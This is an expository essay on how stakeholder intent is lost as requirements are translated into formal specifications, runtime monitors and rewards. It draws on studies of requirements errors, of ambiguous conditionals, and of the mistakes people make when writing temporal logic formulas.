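# Where intent gets lost when specifications are translated step by step

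## What a specification chain is and what it means to lose intent

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, and producing one usually takes several steps. Someone wants something from an aircraft, a program or a robot. An engineer writes this down as an ordinary sentence, the requirement. A specialist or a piece of software turns the requirement into a formal specification, which is a statement in a language with exact semantics that a machine can check. Another person or program then uses the formal specification to derive something that acts on the system itself. This may be a monitor, which watches the running system and reports violations, or a reward, which is the number that a learning system receives at each step and learns to accumulate. This sequence of translations is a specification chain. Whoever carries out a later step usually works from the previous document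 alone, so a condition that drops out early tends to stay out.

*Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) contains an aviation requirement that illustrates the chain. An aeroplane flying too slowly risks stalling, meaning that it suddenly loses lift. The requirement is therefore that, while flying, the autopilot must respond to any airspeed below 100 m/s by bringing it up to 100 m/s or more within 10 seconds. The stakeholders, the people whose wishes the system should serve, are everyone who flies in the aeroplane or is responsible for it. An engineer writes the requirement and rephrases it in a restricted form of English, and NASA's software then generates the formula and the monitor's code. In other projects, a person trained in logic or a language model writes the formula. When a machine does this step, it is called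 autoformalization.

Many projects skip links or merge them. A designer of a learning system may write a reward directly from an idea of the task, without first expressing it in a sentence or a formula. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar of software researchers, describes "vibe coding", where the only specification is the history of a user's prompts and feedback up to the moment the user accepts the result. Some participants kept the word "specification" for a description of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly any software artifact, including code. The narrower sense is more useful for asking where intent gets lost, because it keeps the description separate from the thing it describes.

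### Intent and specification as two sets

We can call a translation lossy only if we have something to compare it with. This section defines intent as the set *I* of behaviours the stakeholder would accept, whether or not anyone has written them down. A behaviour is an input-output pair for a program that computes an answer, and a trace (the recorded sequence of states or events in one run) for a system that keeps running. A specification also defines a set, *S*, which contains the behaviours that satisfy it.

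The specification is faithful if *S* = *I*. It is too permissive if some behaviour in *S* lies outside *I*, and too strict if some behaviour in *I* lies outside *S*. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use terms from logic, calling a formula sound when *S* ⊆ *I* and complete when *I* ⊆ *S*. A formula that is too permissive is therefore unsound, and one that is too strict is incomplete.

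Sorting a list is the standard small example. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) considers a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. The specification omits the condition that the output contain the same items as the input. Every correctly sorted list is still in *S*, but so are many lists that nobody wants, so the specification is too permissive without being too strict. Now suppose the person who writes the formula takes "increasing" to mean strictly increasing. The input 3, 1, 3 should give 1, 3, 3, but the formula forbids that output because two neighbours are equal. The specification is then both too permissive and too strict. This is common enough that placing specifications on a single scale from loose to tight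 is misleading.

Dai and colleagues show both failures on a less familiar task. The program should return the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. One faulty formula allows −1 for every list. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (positions count from zero), but a program that returns −1 also passes. Another faulty formula requires the answer to be a position where the list descends, so it rejects the intended −1 for a list that never descends.

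Translating the airspeed requirement can go wrong in the same two directions. If a translator drops "while flying", a parked aeroplane violates the formula after ten seconds on the ground. If the translator drops "within 10 seconds", an aeroplane that takes a minute to recover satisfies it.

In a talk that Chechik and colleagues summarise, the computer scientist Federico Mora explained that when a checker filters programs proposed by a language model, an overly restrictive specification makes the checker block valid programs, and an overly forgiving one lets incorrect programs through. People would probably notice an overly restrictive specification sooner, because somebody asks why a correct program failed, while nobody has a reason to examine a wrong program that passed.

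### Temporal logic, monitors and rewards

Many formal specifications of running systems use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, explain it with a panel of coloured lights. A trace is an infinite sequence *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, where each state is the set of lights that are on at that step. To the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", LTL adds four operators whose truth depends on later states:

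- G(*p*), "always": *p* holds now and at every later step.
- F(*p*), "eventually": *p* holds now or at some later step.
- X(*p*), "next": *p* holds one step from now.
- *p* U *q*, "until": *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.

In the traces below, R means only the red light is on, B means only the blue light is on, and – means both are off. The last state of each trace repeats forever.

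| Formula | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| G(Red) | R, R, R … | R, –, R … |
| F(Red) | –, –, R, – … | –, –, – … |
| X(Red) | –, R, – … | R, –, R … |
| Red U Blue | R, R, B, – … | R, –, B … |

F(Red) is true if the red light is on now, even if it never comes on again. X(Red) depends only on the second state, so the red light in the first and third states of the violating trace doesn't affect it. Red U Blue is true if the blue light is on in the first state, even if the red light is never on. It is false if the blue light never comes on, even if the red light stays on forever.

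Operators can be nested. G(F(Red)) means that the red light will always come on again, while F(G(Red)) means that from some point on it stays lit. A light that blinks forever satisfies only the first. The most useful nesting requires that a request eventually gets a response. Greenman and colleagues give the example of a lift that eventually arrives at a floor whenever someone presses the call button there, written G(call → F(arrive)). Each such formula describes a set of traces, so the comparison between *S* and *I* applies to it directly.

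Plain LTL measures time in steps, so engineers who need to express a deadline in seconds use metric versions of the logic, which attach time bounds to the operators. Perez and colleagues use a metric version whose operators refer to the past ("has always been", "since"). This suits a monitor because, at any moment, only the trace up to that point exists.

A monitor checks the trace while the system runs. In the design Perez and colleagues describe, the surrounding application polls the sensors, stores their values in variables and calls the monitor, which evaluates the formula on the trace so far. If the formula is false, the monitor triggers a handler, which is code that the user must supply and that may log the violation or take corrective action. An alarm therefore means that the system has violated the formula. Whether the stakeholder would also object to what the system did depends on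 the earlier links in the chain.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, uses the end of the chain differently. At each step *t* the environment is in a state, for instance a certain speed, altitude and throttle position. The learner takes an action, such as opening the throttle. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward *r*ₜ. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of

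*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but usually not including 1, sets how much a later reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and at γ = 0.99 about 90%.

A formula divides behaviours into allowed and forbidden ones, whereas a reward ranks them, which can blur a sharp limit in the requirement. Suppose that a step lasts one second, that γ is 0.99, and that the learner earns 1 for every second at or above 100 m/s. An aeroplane that regains its speed after 10 seconds and keeps it collects a total of about 90.4. One that needs 11 seconds, and so breaks the requirement, collects about 89.5. Missing the 10-second limit by a second lowers the total about as much as any other one-second delay near the limit. Comparing a reward with intent therefore requires checking whether the highest-scoring behaviours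 lie in *I*, because training pushes the learner towards them even if they don't.

### Why only the stakeholder can settle whether a specification is faithful

A program verifier is software that takes a program and a specification and proves that the program meets the specification on every possible input. As Amster and colleagues stress, the verifier never receives the sentence that the specification is meant to express, so the proof for the empty-list "sorter" still goes through. Their benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of description and contract for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification. This shows that a verifier can accept each of these mismatches, but it doesn't show how often mismatches occur in practice, because the builders of the underlying collection selected for programs that pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes also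 checking that what the program guarantees refers to a named definition from the specification, but notes that a definition that is true of everything would still pass.

This gap matters more now because language models write specifications as well as code, and because machine-checked proofs have become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, was content to let models write proofs because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. More of the remaining risk is therefore in the statement being proved.

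Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that no machine, however capable, could close the gap by checking the specification against the intent itself. They model intent as a set of acceptable programs, because several programs will usually do. If a user wants a copy of a code repository, for example, a program that first reinstalls the copying tool is also fine. No procedure can test directly whether a given program belongs to the set, since only the user knows what is in it, and the user may not be able to read programs. The machine gets a description in ordinary language, which has no formal meaning and leaves things out. "Create a file at /some/path" omits the file's contents, owner and permissions. A machine can check a program against a formula and compare the formula with the description, but the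 part of the intent that the description leaves out is in neither. Councilman and colleagues conclude that the user has to confirm that the specification matches the intent, and they present this as a property of the problem rather than a design choice in their system.

Tests could replace the formula, and people find them easier to judge, but a finite list of examples fixes only a few points of the set, and a test may itself check the wrong thing. Councilman and colleagues mention that the obvious test for whether someone has installed the Python package numpy is to import it, but the import also succeeds if a file called numpy.py is in the current directory. A model with enough knowledge of the world can often guess what the description omits. For example, a language model that knows about aeroplanes will probably infer that nobody wants a stall alarm on a parked one. Such guesses make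 a match more likely and may save the stakeholder a lot of questions, but a guess is right only if it agrees with the answer the stakeholder would give.

The stakeholder is still not a reliable checker. On the Debian operating system, the numpy package is called python3-numpy, and a user who does not know this may approve a specification with the wrong name. Councilman and colleagues therefore want the formal text to use only concepts the user understands, with a trusted knowledge base filling in the package names. The set *I* is also an idealisation, because it assumes that the stakeholder already has an answer for every behaviour, and people often find their answer only when they meet the case. Mauricio Castillo-Effen, an engineer at Lockheed whose seminar talk Chechik and colleagues summarise, gave human designers and groups of AI agents the same task, designing search-and-rescue drones.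 In his preliminary results, the humans repeatedly reformulated the problem and settled its meaning step by step before they formalised anything. People who work this way are still forming *I* during the translation.

### Mistranslation, ambiguity and texts that were already wrong

When a formula and an intention differ, the fault can lie with the translator, the sentence, or nobody in particular. A third set between the other two helps locate the fault. This set, *R*, contains the behaviours that the sentence allows when a competent reader reads it literally.

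In a mistranslation, *S* differs from *R*. For example, someone types 100 seconds where the requirement has 10, or leaves out "while flying". A second reader can in principle find the error by comparing the sentence with the formula, without speaking to the stakeholder.

An ambiguous sentence has more than one defensible candidate for *R*. The airspeed requirement could mean that the aeroplane must hold 100 m/s once it gets there, or only that it must touch that speed for an instant before the ten seconds are up. Councilman and colleagues give an example from Ansible, a tool that configures remote machines from a central computer called the controller. An instruction to copy a file from one path to another could mean duplicating it on the remote machine, sending it from the controller to the remote machine, or fetching it from the remote machine to the controller. They meant the first, but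 all six language models they tried wrote code for the second, possibly because it is the default of Ansible's copy command. This is a single prompt, but it shows that agreement among translators can come from a shared habit and need not be evidence of what the user meant.

Whether those six models made a mistake depends on the rule used to judge them. Dai and colleagues stipulate that an ambiguous text means whatever the user has in mind, and by that rule all six were wrong. A reader who had only the sentence would have little reason to call them wrong. The choice of rule affects any measured error rate, because a test that compares each formula with one reference translation will count a defensible second reading as an error. Such a test therefore partly measures how well the sentences are written.

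In the remaining case, the translation is faithful but the original text was already wrong, so *S* equals *R*, and *R* differs from *I*. Suppose the aeroplane actually stalls at 110 m/s. The sentence with 100 in it is clear, the formula matches it exactly, and the monitor computes the formula without a bug, yet the aeroplane can stall at 105 m/s with no alarm. Comparing any document in the chain with the one before it won't reveal the error. Somebody who knows the aeroplane has to look at the number. The same is true when the original text leaves out information. Castillo-Effen questions the assumption, common in work on automatic formalization, that requirements contain what a translator needs.

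## From what people want to written requirements

A written requirement can differ from what the stakeholder wants before anyone translates it into logic. One reason is that a need can go unstated. In 2007, F-22 fighter jets on their first deployment had a software failure connected with the International Date Line. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement about crossing the line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

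Wrong facts are another source of error. The Gemini 5 spacecraft landed 130 km short in 1965 because of an error in the data on the Earth's rotation. Ambiguous wording can mislead the reader even when the writer knows exactly what is right. "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown" does not specify whether the message may also appear when there is no error. Writers also leave out conditions. The requirements for one aircraft engine controller stated what it must achieve, but not when this obligation begins and ends.

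People also write a solution instead of the goal. Suppose the goal is to fly faster, but the airspeed requirement is that the autopilot open the throttle. An autopilot that gains speed by lowering the nose would violate the requirement, while one that opens the throttle of a dead engine would satisfy it.

### Counts of errors and opinions about them

Missing requirements rank first both in counts of actual errors and in surveys of practitioners' opinions, but the two kinds of evidence differ on other points. Frattini's count in *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024) started with 100 problem reports that experts at the telecommunications company Ericsson had traced to the requirements phase. Frattini and a senior Ericsson engineer then excluded 21 cases that turned out to have other causes. The largest source of practitioners' opinions is NaPiRE, a series of international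 surveys. In the 2014–15 round, reported in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), representatives of 228 companies in ten countries chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21.

| Problem | Share of 79 cases at Ericsson | Share of 228 companies that put it among their five worst |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or hidden requirements | 67% | 48% |
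| Inconsistent requirements | 14% | 19% |
| Ambiguous or too abstract requirements | 10% | 33% |
| Incorrect requirements | 5% | not on the list |
| Solutions in place of goals | not a category | 25% |

One column gives shares of errors and the other gives shares of companies, so only the rankings are comparable. Ambiguity ranks above inconsistency in the survey and slightly below it in the error count. The count comes from a single company, and an issue tracker probably understates ambiguity, because colleagues who clear up a vague sentence in conversation have nothing to report. The survey doesn't measure how much practitioners worry about wrong facts, since its list had no separate entry for a requirement that is clear but wrong.

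Frattini also interviewed eight Ericsson engineers, who complained most often about requirements that prescribe a solution. They thought such requirements caused misunderstandings and gaps in testing, but also made it easier to estimate effort and plan. A team that removes every prescribed solution may therefore find estimating and planning harder. As for causes, the companies in NaPiRE most often blamed lack of time and inexperienced staff (18% each), while 9% mentioned customers who don't know what they want.

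The other counts come mainly from spaceflight. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. All had potentially serious effects, and engineers caught them during integration and system testing. According to Prokop's summary of the result, safety-related software errors arise most often from requirements. Prokop's own collection contains 55 failures between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. Missing code was the problem in 40% of these failures, and traditional programming mistakes in only 16%.

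That 40% is a generous estimate of missing requirements, because Prokop's team asked with hindsight whether additional code would have averted the failure. Prokop thinks that real requirements are far less detailed than they would need to be to prevent many of these cases. The team also judged that 16% of the failures depended on something nobody could have found out beforehand with reasonable effort. More thorough interviews with stakeholders would not have helped in those cases. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, likewise argue that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

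All these figures describe errors that somebody noticed. They give no rate of error per requirement, because nobody counted how many requirements were right.

### Two readings of "if"

Ambiguity is easier to measure directly, by giving many readers the same sentence. For *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues gave twelve conditional sentences to 104 people who work with requirements. Nearly all were in Germany and were not native speakers of English. Four sentences came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, whose behaviour participants could be expected to know. Four came from NASA and European Space Agency documents about less familiar systems. The last four had the same form as the car-door sentences, but with abstract names such as "event A". Each set had one sentence with each of the words "if", "when",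 "while" and "after".

For every sentence of the form "if A then B", the participants answered two multiple-choice questions. One was what happens if A does not occur. Fischbach and colleagues took the answer "B does not occur" to mean that A is necessary for B, and the answer "not defined in the statement" to mean that A is only sufficient. A further option, that B occurs nevertheless, was there to catch careless readers. The other question was whether B happens at the same time as A, immediately afterwards or at some indefinite later point, or whether timing is irrelevant. Each pair of answers corresponds to a logical formula. If A and B happen at the same time, the two readings are:

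- A is sufficient for B: G(A → B)
- A is also necessary for B: G(A ↔ B)

Here → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if". The first formula becomes G(A → X(B)) if B must follow immediately, and G(A → F(B)) if B must follow at some later point.

Suppose a car's dashboard still shows an error message after a mechanic has repaired the fault. There is a message but no error, so the car satisfies G(A → B) and violates G(A ↔ B). The two formulas agree for every other combination of error and message. Only a tester who reads the sentence in the stricter way has a reason to write a test for this case.

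The participants split almost evenly. Of 1,248 answers, 51% treated A as only sufficient, 46.9% treated it as also necessary, and the remaining 2.1% failed the check for careless reading. Participants' answers also depended somewhat on whether they knew the system. For the car door, 45% of the answers treated A as only sufficient and 54.3% treated it as also necessary. For the same sentence forms with abstract names, 55% treated A as only sufficient. Knowing how a car door works therefore seems to shift about one answer in ten.

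The participants also disagreed about timing. Most agreed that "while" means at the same time, but no interpretation of "when" had a clear majority across the three sets. More than half of the participants chose the same pair of answers, and so the same formula, for only two of the twelve sentences.

These figures measure disagreement about what the sentence covers, which is not quite the same as disagreement about what the system should do. Someone who answers "not defined in the statement" may still not want a false error message. Fixing one reading for every "if", as some writing guidelines do, would not help either. The stricter reading suits the error message, but applied to the airspeed requirement it would forbid the autopilot to speed up an aeroplane already flying at 120 m/s. Fischbach and colleagues recommend that authors always state what should happen when the condition is false,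 and that tools which generate tests from requirements prompt the author to confirm whether the negative case is valid.

Their own formula for the stricter reading also has a problem. To say that A is necessary, they add G(¬A → ¬F(B)), where ¬ means "not". Read literally, this forbids B at every later step once A has been false. A system that starts up without an error could then never show an error message, even when a real error occurs. The survey's percentages don't depend on this formula, because they come from the multiple-choice answers.

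### Whether testers correct a wrong requirement

An error in a requirement would matter less if the people working from the text noticed and corrected it. *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (Mund, Femmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this with 41 students in Munich. The students had 45 minutes to write test cases for three use cases (descriptions of how a user and a system interact) from a real industrial specification. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and, for two of the groups, inserted two false statements into one use case.

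One statement was obviously false. It had the system show an error message when the data was complete and valid, instead of importing the data. The other looked reasonable, but it had a plausibility algorithm check the data records before activation, whereas the company wanted an employee to approve and activate them.

Students who received the correct text wrote correct tests for both points. Of those who received the obvious error, 80% noticed it but only 47% wrote a correct test, so about a third noticed the error and still didn't test for the right behaviour. None of those who received the subtle error noticed it or wrote a correct test for it, so a system that activated records without human approval would have passed their tests.

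Two of the four groups had first heard a briefing on the company's business process, which included the correct behaviour in both cases. The briefing made little difference. With the obvious error, 50% of the briefed students wrote correct tests, against 44% of the others. Judging by the percentages, these subgroups had about six and nine members, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The subtle error is more informative, because none of the briefed students used the right answer, even though they had been in the room when the speaker gave it.

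Experienced testers might do better. The rules also forbade questions during the task, although some students tried to ask. In a real project, a puzzled tester can call the customer, but that wouldn't have helped with the subtle error because it didn't puzzle anyone.

Mund and colleagues also rewrote five correct requirements in negative form, without changing their meaning. For example, "The user must enter at least one character" became "The user is not allowed to enter zero characters." When students tested the negative versions, 93% of their tests were correct, compared with 90% for the positive versions. However, they left more of the negative versions untested, 51% compared with 38%. If wording had no effect, chance would produce a difference like this about 15% of the time, so the evidence for harm is weak. In this experiment, a requirement's content mattered far more than whether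 it was phrased negatively.

### Passive voice and the evidence for style rules

Guides to writing requirements often advise against the passive voice because it can hide who acts, as in "If the settings are changed" rather than "If an administrator changes the settings." The advice is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Henning Femmer and two co-authors ran a controlled experiment on the rule in 2014. When Frattini, Fucci and colleagues reanalysed it in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024), they knew of no other.

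The experiment had 15 participants, nearly all of them students. Each read seven one-sentence requirements and, for each one, drew a domain model, a diagram of the people and things involved and the links between them. Seven participants read active sentences and eight read passive ones. Femmer and his co-authors then counted what was missing from the diagrams. Over all seven requirements, participants missed an average of 4.14 links with active sentences and 7.88 with passive ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The passive group also missed more people (1.00 against 0.43) and more things (2.00 against 1.29), but these differences were not significant. The original conclusion was that passive sentences make readers miss links.

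With groups this small, a few weak modellers on one side can produce such a gap. Frattini and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible effects and uses the data to update that range, rather than giving a yes or no. Their model allowed for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between requirements. It also allowed for people and things missing from a diagram, since their links would be missing too. The passive still slightly raised the expected number of missing links, but the ranges for active and passive sentences overlapped. There was still a real chance that the passive has no effect or even helps.

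The adjustment for missing people is open to question. A passive sentence that hides the administrator could lead the reader to leave out both the administrator and the link to the settings. The lost link would then be part of the harm the passive does, but the adjustment would remove it from the estimate. The reanalysis is a good reason to stop citing the 2014 result as proof of harm, but 15 participants are too few to show that the passive is harmless.

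Many other style rules have even less evidence behind them. Frattini and colleagues cite an earlier review of 57 studies that proposed criteria for good requirements. Forty of the studies discussed what happens when a requirement doesn't meet the criteria, and 11 offered empirical evidence. *Measuring the Fitness-for-Purpose of Requirements*, by Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024), proposes judging a requirement by how well people can implement it, test it or estimate its cost. The same requirement can be better for one task than for another. For example, pictures of the planned screens seem to make requirements easier to understand but harder to maintain.

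This affects how much weight to give tools that scan requirements for bad style. A tool that flags every passive sentence counts rule violations, but we don't know how many of those sentences anyone would misunderstand. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues cite a study of car industry requirements in which experts found passive sentences mostly unproblematic, because the surrounding text often supplied the missing information. A reviewer would do better to check whether a reader can tell who is supposed to act in each sentence.

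### What came to light when engineers formalized an engine controller

Translating a requirement into a formal language can itself expose what is missing from it. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) describe such a case. An aerospace company gave them 14 English requirements for aircraft engine control software and 20 abstract test cases, which used letters in place of actual values. They translated the requirements with FRET, a NASA tool that turns a restricted form of English into temporal logic.

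The first requirement began, "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". In their first version, Farrell and colleagues turned each phrase into a variable that is true or false. If *sensorfaults* and *trackingPilotCommands* are true, the controller shall satisfy *controlObjectives*. They could do this for all 14 requirements, and FRET has a formula for each. But since nobody had yet defined the variables, these formulas were as vague as the English. The sentences also gave no deadline, and FRET assumes "eventually" when the user leaves out the timing, so the formulas set no limit on how late the controller could meet its objectives.

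The useful step was to ask what each variable stood for. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, describe the procedure as a cycle: discuss the requirements with the company, write them in restricted English, and repeat until they contain enough detail. The meetings lasted an hour and took place monthly for ten months, with extra ones when necessary. They led to 28 more detailed requirements, and the main clarifications were these:

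| In the English requirements | What the engineers settled on |
|---|---|
| "sensor faults" | A sensor's value is too far from its nominal value, or there is no value |
| "tracking pilot commands" | The pilot's input calls for a new thrust, and the engine has to move from the old thrust to the new one |
| "control objectives", with three examples after "e.g." | Only those three: how long the engine takes to settle, how far it overshoots and how much error remains |
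| No start or end | The obligation starts when the gap between the reference value and the measured value exceeds one limit, and lasts until the gap falls below another |
| The controller shall "appropriately switch" between modes | The switch depends on the gap between the set and the measured speed of a compressor, with separate requirements for changes that the pilot causes and changes that come from outside |

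The test cases showed what "sensor faults" meant. Most of the other answers came from conversations with the company's engineers. They knew, for instance, that the list after "e.g." was complete, although the abbreviation usually introduces a partial list. The start and end conditions were not in the English requirements, so no translator could have recovered them from those 14 sentences. Farrell and colleagues also admit that they misunderstood some of the text at first.

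The company said FRET was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements. It is unclear how much the tool itself helped, because no second team worked through the same requirements in ten months of meetings without it.

Some discrepancies may have remained even after this much attention. In one test case for sensor faults, the sensor deviates from its nominal value by at most R per cent. The detailed formula, which the company checked, applies when the deviation exceeds R. The formula fits the idea that a fault is a value too far from normal, but a test that stays within R would never trigger the requirement it was meant to check.

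## Errors people make when they put requirements into temporal logic

A clear and complete requirement can still be translated into the wrong temporal logic formula. Engineers who use a tool such as FRET let software write the formula, but in many projects a person writes it by hand. *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman and colleagues, was the first study of what people misunderstand about LTL when they do this. The idea came from a research talk in which a roboticist's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed it.

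The study ran in four rounds between 2020 and 2022. In round 1, 90 students on a logic course at an American university answered questions and invented new ones for each other, using software that prioritised questions that caused disagreement. Greenman and colleagues made a survey from the most revealing questions, and 57 students took it in round 2 the following year. In round 3, the participants were 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of systems. In round 4, 11 more students thought aloud as they answered, which helped to distinguish slips from mistaken beliefs.

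From round 2 onwards, participants translated LTL formulas into English, translated English sentences into LTL, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. A formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. Two of the researchers developed a code book with eleven labels for the wrong answers. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

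| Round | Participants | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

People do worst at writing formulas, the task that creates specifications and where an error does the most damage. The researchers did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, on one-sentence requirements about three lights. That figure is based on 58 formulas, two from each researcher.

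The gap between reading and writing may be smaller than the table suggests. Someone who renders Red U Green as "Red is on until Green is on" gets credit whatever they think "until" means, which is partly why Greenman and colleagues added the task with traces. Also, 18 of the wrong formulas in round 2 were defensible, because they fitted a reading of the English that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. For instance, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off. Without these 18, the error rate for writing in round 2 would be about 41%. The researchers then reworded the questions, and no such answers appeared in round 4, but the error rate was 47% again.

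### The main misconceptions

The table gives a small example of each misconception. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and RB is a state in which both lights are on. As before, the last state of each trace repeats forever.

| Misconception | Intended meaning | Formula for the intended meaning | Formula written | Trace that separates them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | Whenever red is on, blue comes on then or later | G(Red → F(Blue)) | Red → F(Blue) | –, R, – … wrongly passes | Too permissive |
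| "Eventually" goes without saying | The same | G(Red → F(Blue)) | G(Red → Blue) | R, B, – … wrongly fails | Too strict |
| The second part of "until" need not happen | Red stays on until blue comes on, if it ever does | (Red U Blue) ∨ G(Red) | Red U Blue | R, R, R … wrongly fails | Too strict |
| The first part of "until" must then stop | Red stays on until blue has replaced it | Red U (Blue ∧ ¬Red) | Red U Blue | R, RB, RB … wrongly passes | Too permissive |
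| Right constraint, wrong moment | Whenever red is on, blue is on one step later | G(Red → X(Blue)) | G(Red → Blue) | R, B, – … wrongly fails; RB, –, – … wrongly passes | Both |
| "Eventually" picks out the first occasion | Red is on in exactly one state | ¬Red U (Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))) | F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))) | R, –, R, – … wrongly passes | Too permissive |

A missing "always" was the most common writing error in every round. It appeared in 47 of the roughly 134 wrong formulas in round 2, and every writing question had at least one such error. Without the operator, a formula constrains only the first state. For example, the lift requirement would then cover a passenger who presses the button at the first step but nobody afterwards. That makes the requirement too permissive, but dropping "always" from the condition of an "if" makes the formula too strict, since Red → Blue requires a blue light in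 more cases than G(Red) → Blue does.

A missing "eventually" was rarer, with ten cases in round 2, three in round 4 and none among the researchers. It would also be easier to catch in practice, because no lift can arrive at the instant it is called, so every working lift would fail the check.

The two beliefs about "until" showed up when people read formulas or judged traces. About half the students in round 2, nine of the eleven in round 4 and two researchers accepted that the second part might never happen. Hardly anyone's written formulas revealed this belief, but the survey was poorly suited to detecting it there, because a writer who holds it and wants blue to come on will add that requirement separately. The result, (Red U Blue) ∧ F(Blue), is equivalent to Red U Blue, so it counts as correct. Nobody wrote a formula that showed the other belief, that the first part must stop, but none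 of the five sentences asked for one light to replace another.

In English, "until" doesn't always mean that the first condition stops once the second is met. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about the same line of research, contrasts a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the first robot may stay in its dock with a full battery. If an engineer writes both sentences with a plain U, the second formula lets the motor run forever after arrival, and the first wrongly rules out a robot that stays in its dock forever because its charger is broken.

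Errors about when a constraint applies often involve "and". For "red is on in exactly one state", one researcher wrote ¬Red U (Red ∧ G(¬Red)), omitting only the X that belongs before G. Because G ("always") includes the present state, the formula requires the light to be on and off at once, so no trace can satisfy it. Such an error is easy to discover because every run of the system violates the formula.

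The last misconception in the table is much harder to see. F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))) reads like "at some point red comes on, and after that it stays off", but it allows the light to come on several times before that point. Four of the researchers' formulas and fifteen of the students' contain this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Some students tried to fix this with (¬Red U Red) ∧ F(Red → X(G(¬Red))). Greenman and colleagues object that the two halves can refer to different red states, with anything in between. The formula is even weaker than that, because an "if … then" is true whenever its condition is false, so any moment with the red light off satisfies the second half. A light that comes on at the second step and never goes off again would pass.

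In each of rounds 2 to 4, at least half of the labels on wrong formulas are for a missing "always" or another missing constraint. Most of these errors make the formula too permissive, which is the harder fault to notice.

Notation caused some errors too. The students in round 2 used Electrum, a language in which the "next" operator was written "after". In English, "after" connects two events, so some students put it between two conditions. Electrum silently inserted an "and" and accepted the formula, which then meant something different from what the students intended. The language's maintainers have since agreed to reject such formulas.

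### What English implies without stating it

*Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) reanalysed the wrong formulas from rounds 3 and 4 and proposed a cause for many of them. Linguists use the term implicature for something a speaker means but doesn't state. Gordon's example is "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset." Listeners understand that the mounting came first, although "and" only joins two facts. The order is an implicature because the speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradiction. In LTL, ∧ carries no such order, and both of its halves apply at the same moment. A writer who expects it to behave like the English word will leave out the X, as in the impossible formula above.

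A related effect could explain why people leave out "always" when they write LTL formulas. "The door will open when you approach" can describe a single occasion or how the door behaves every time. Readers infer which is meant from context without noticing a choice, but in LTL the general reading needs the operator G ("always").

By Gordon's count, such effects could account for 12 of the 25 student mistakes (48%) and 12 of the 15 researcher mistakes (80%). The second figure may be too high. For one sentence, the published table gives four explained mistakes by researchers but only two labels, so the named categories cover at most ten of the 15. Gordon also assigned all the labels alone, with the wrong answers in view, and a mistake that fits a linguistic explanation may still have been a slip.

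Most of Gordon's labels concern the missing "always", but people may make that error because they believe a formula applies at every moment unless it states otherwise, rather than because the English misleads them. Half of the researchers' mistakes of this type occurred on two sentences that begin with "Whenever", which comes close to stating the repetition outright. Four researchers and four students also added an "always" when they read the formula Red → X(X(X(Red))), a task with no English sentence to mislead them. Clearer requirements should help if the English is the problem. But if the cause is what people believe about the logic, they will drop the "always" from even a perfectly worded requirement, and it would be better for the tool to prompt the writer to say whether the formula should hold throughout.

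### Later studies and how far the results carry over

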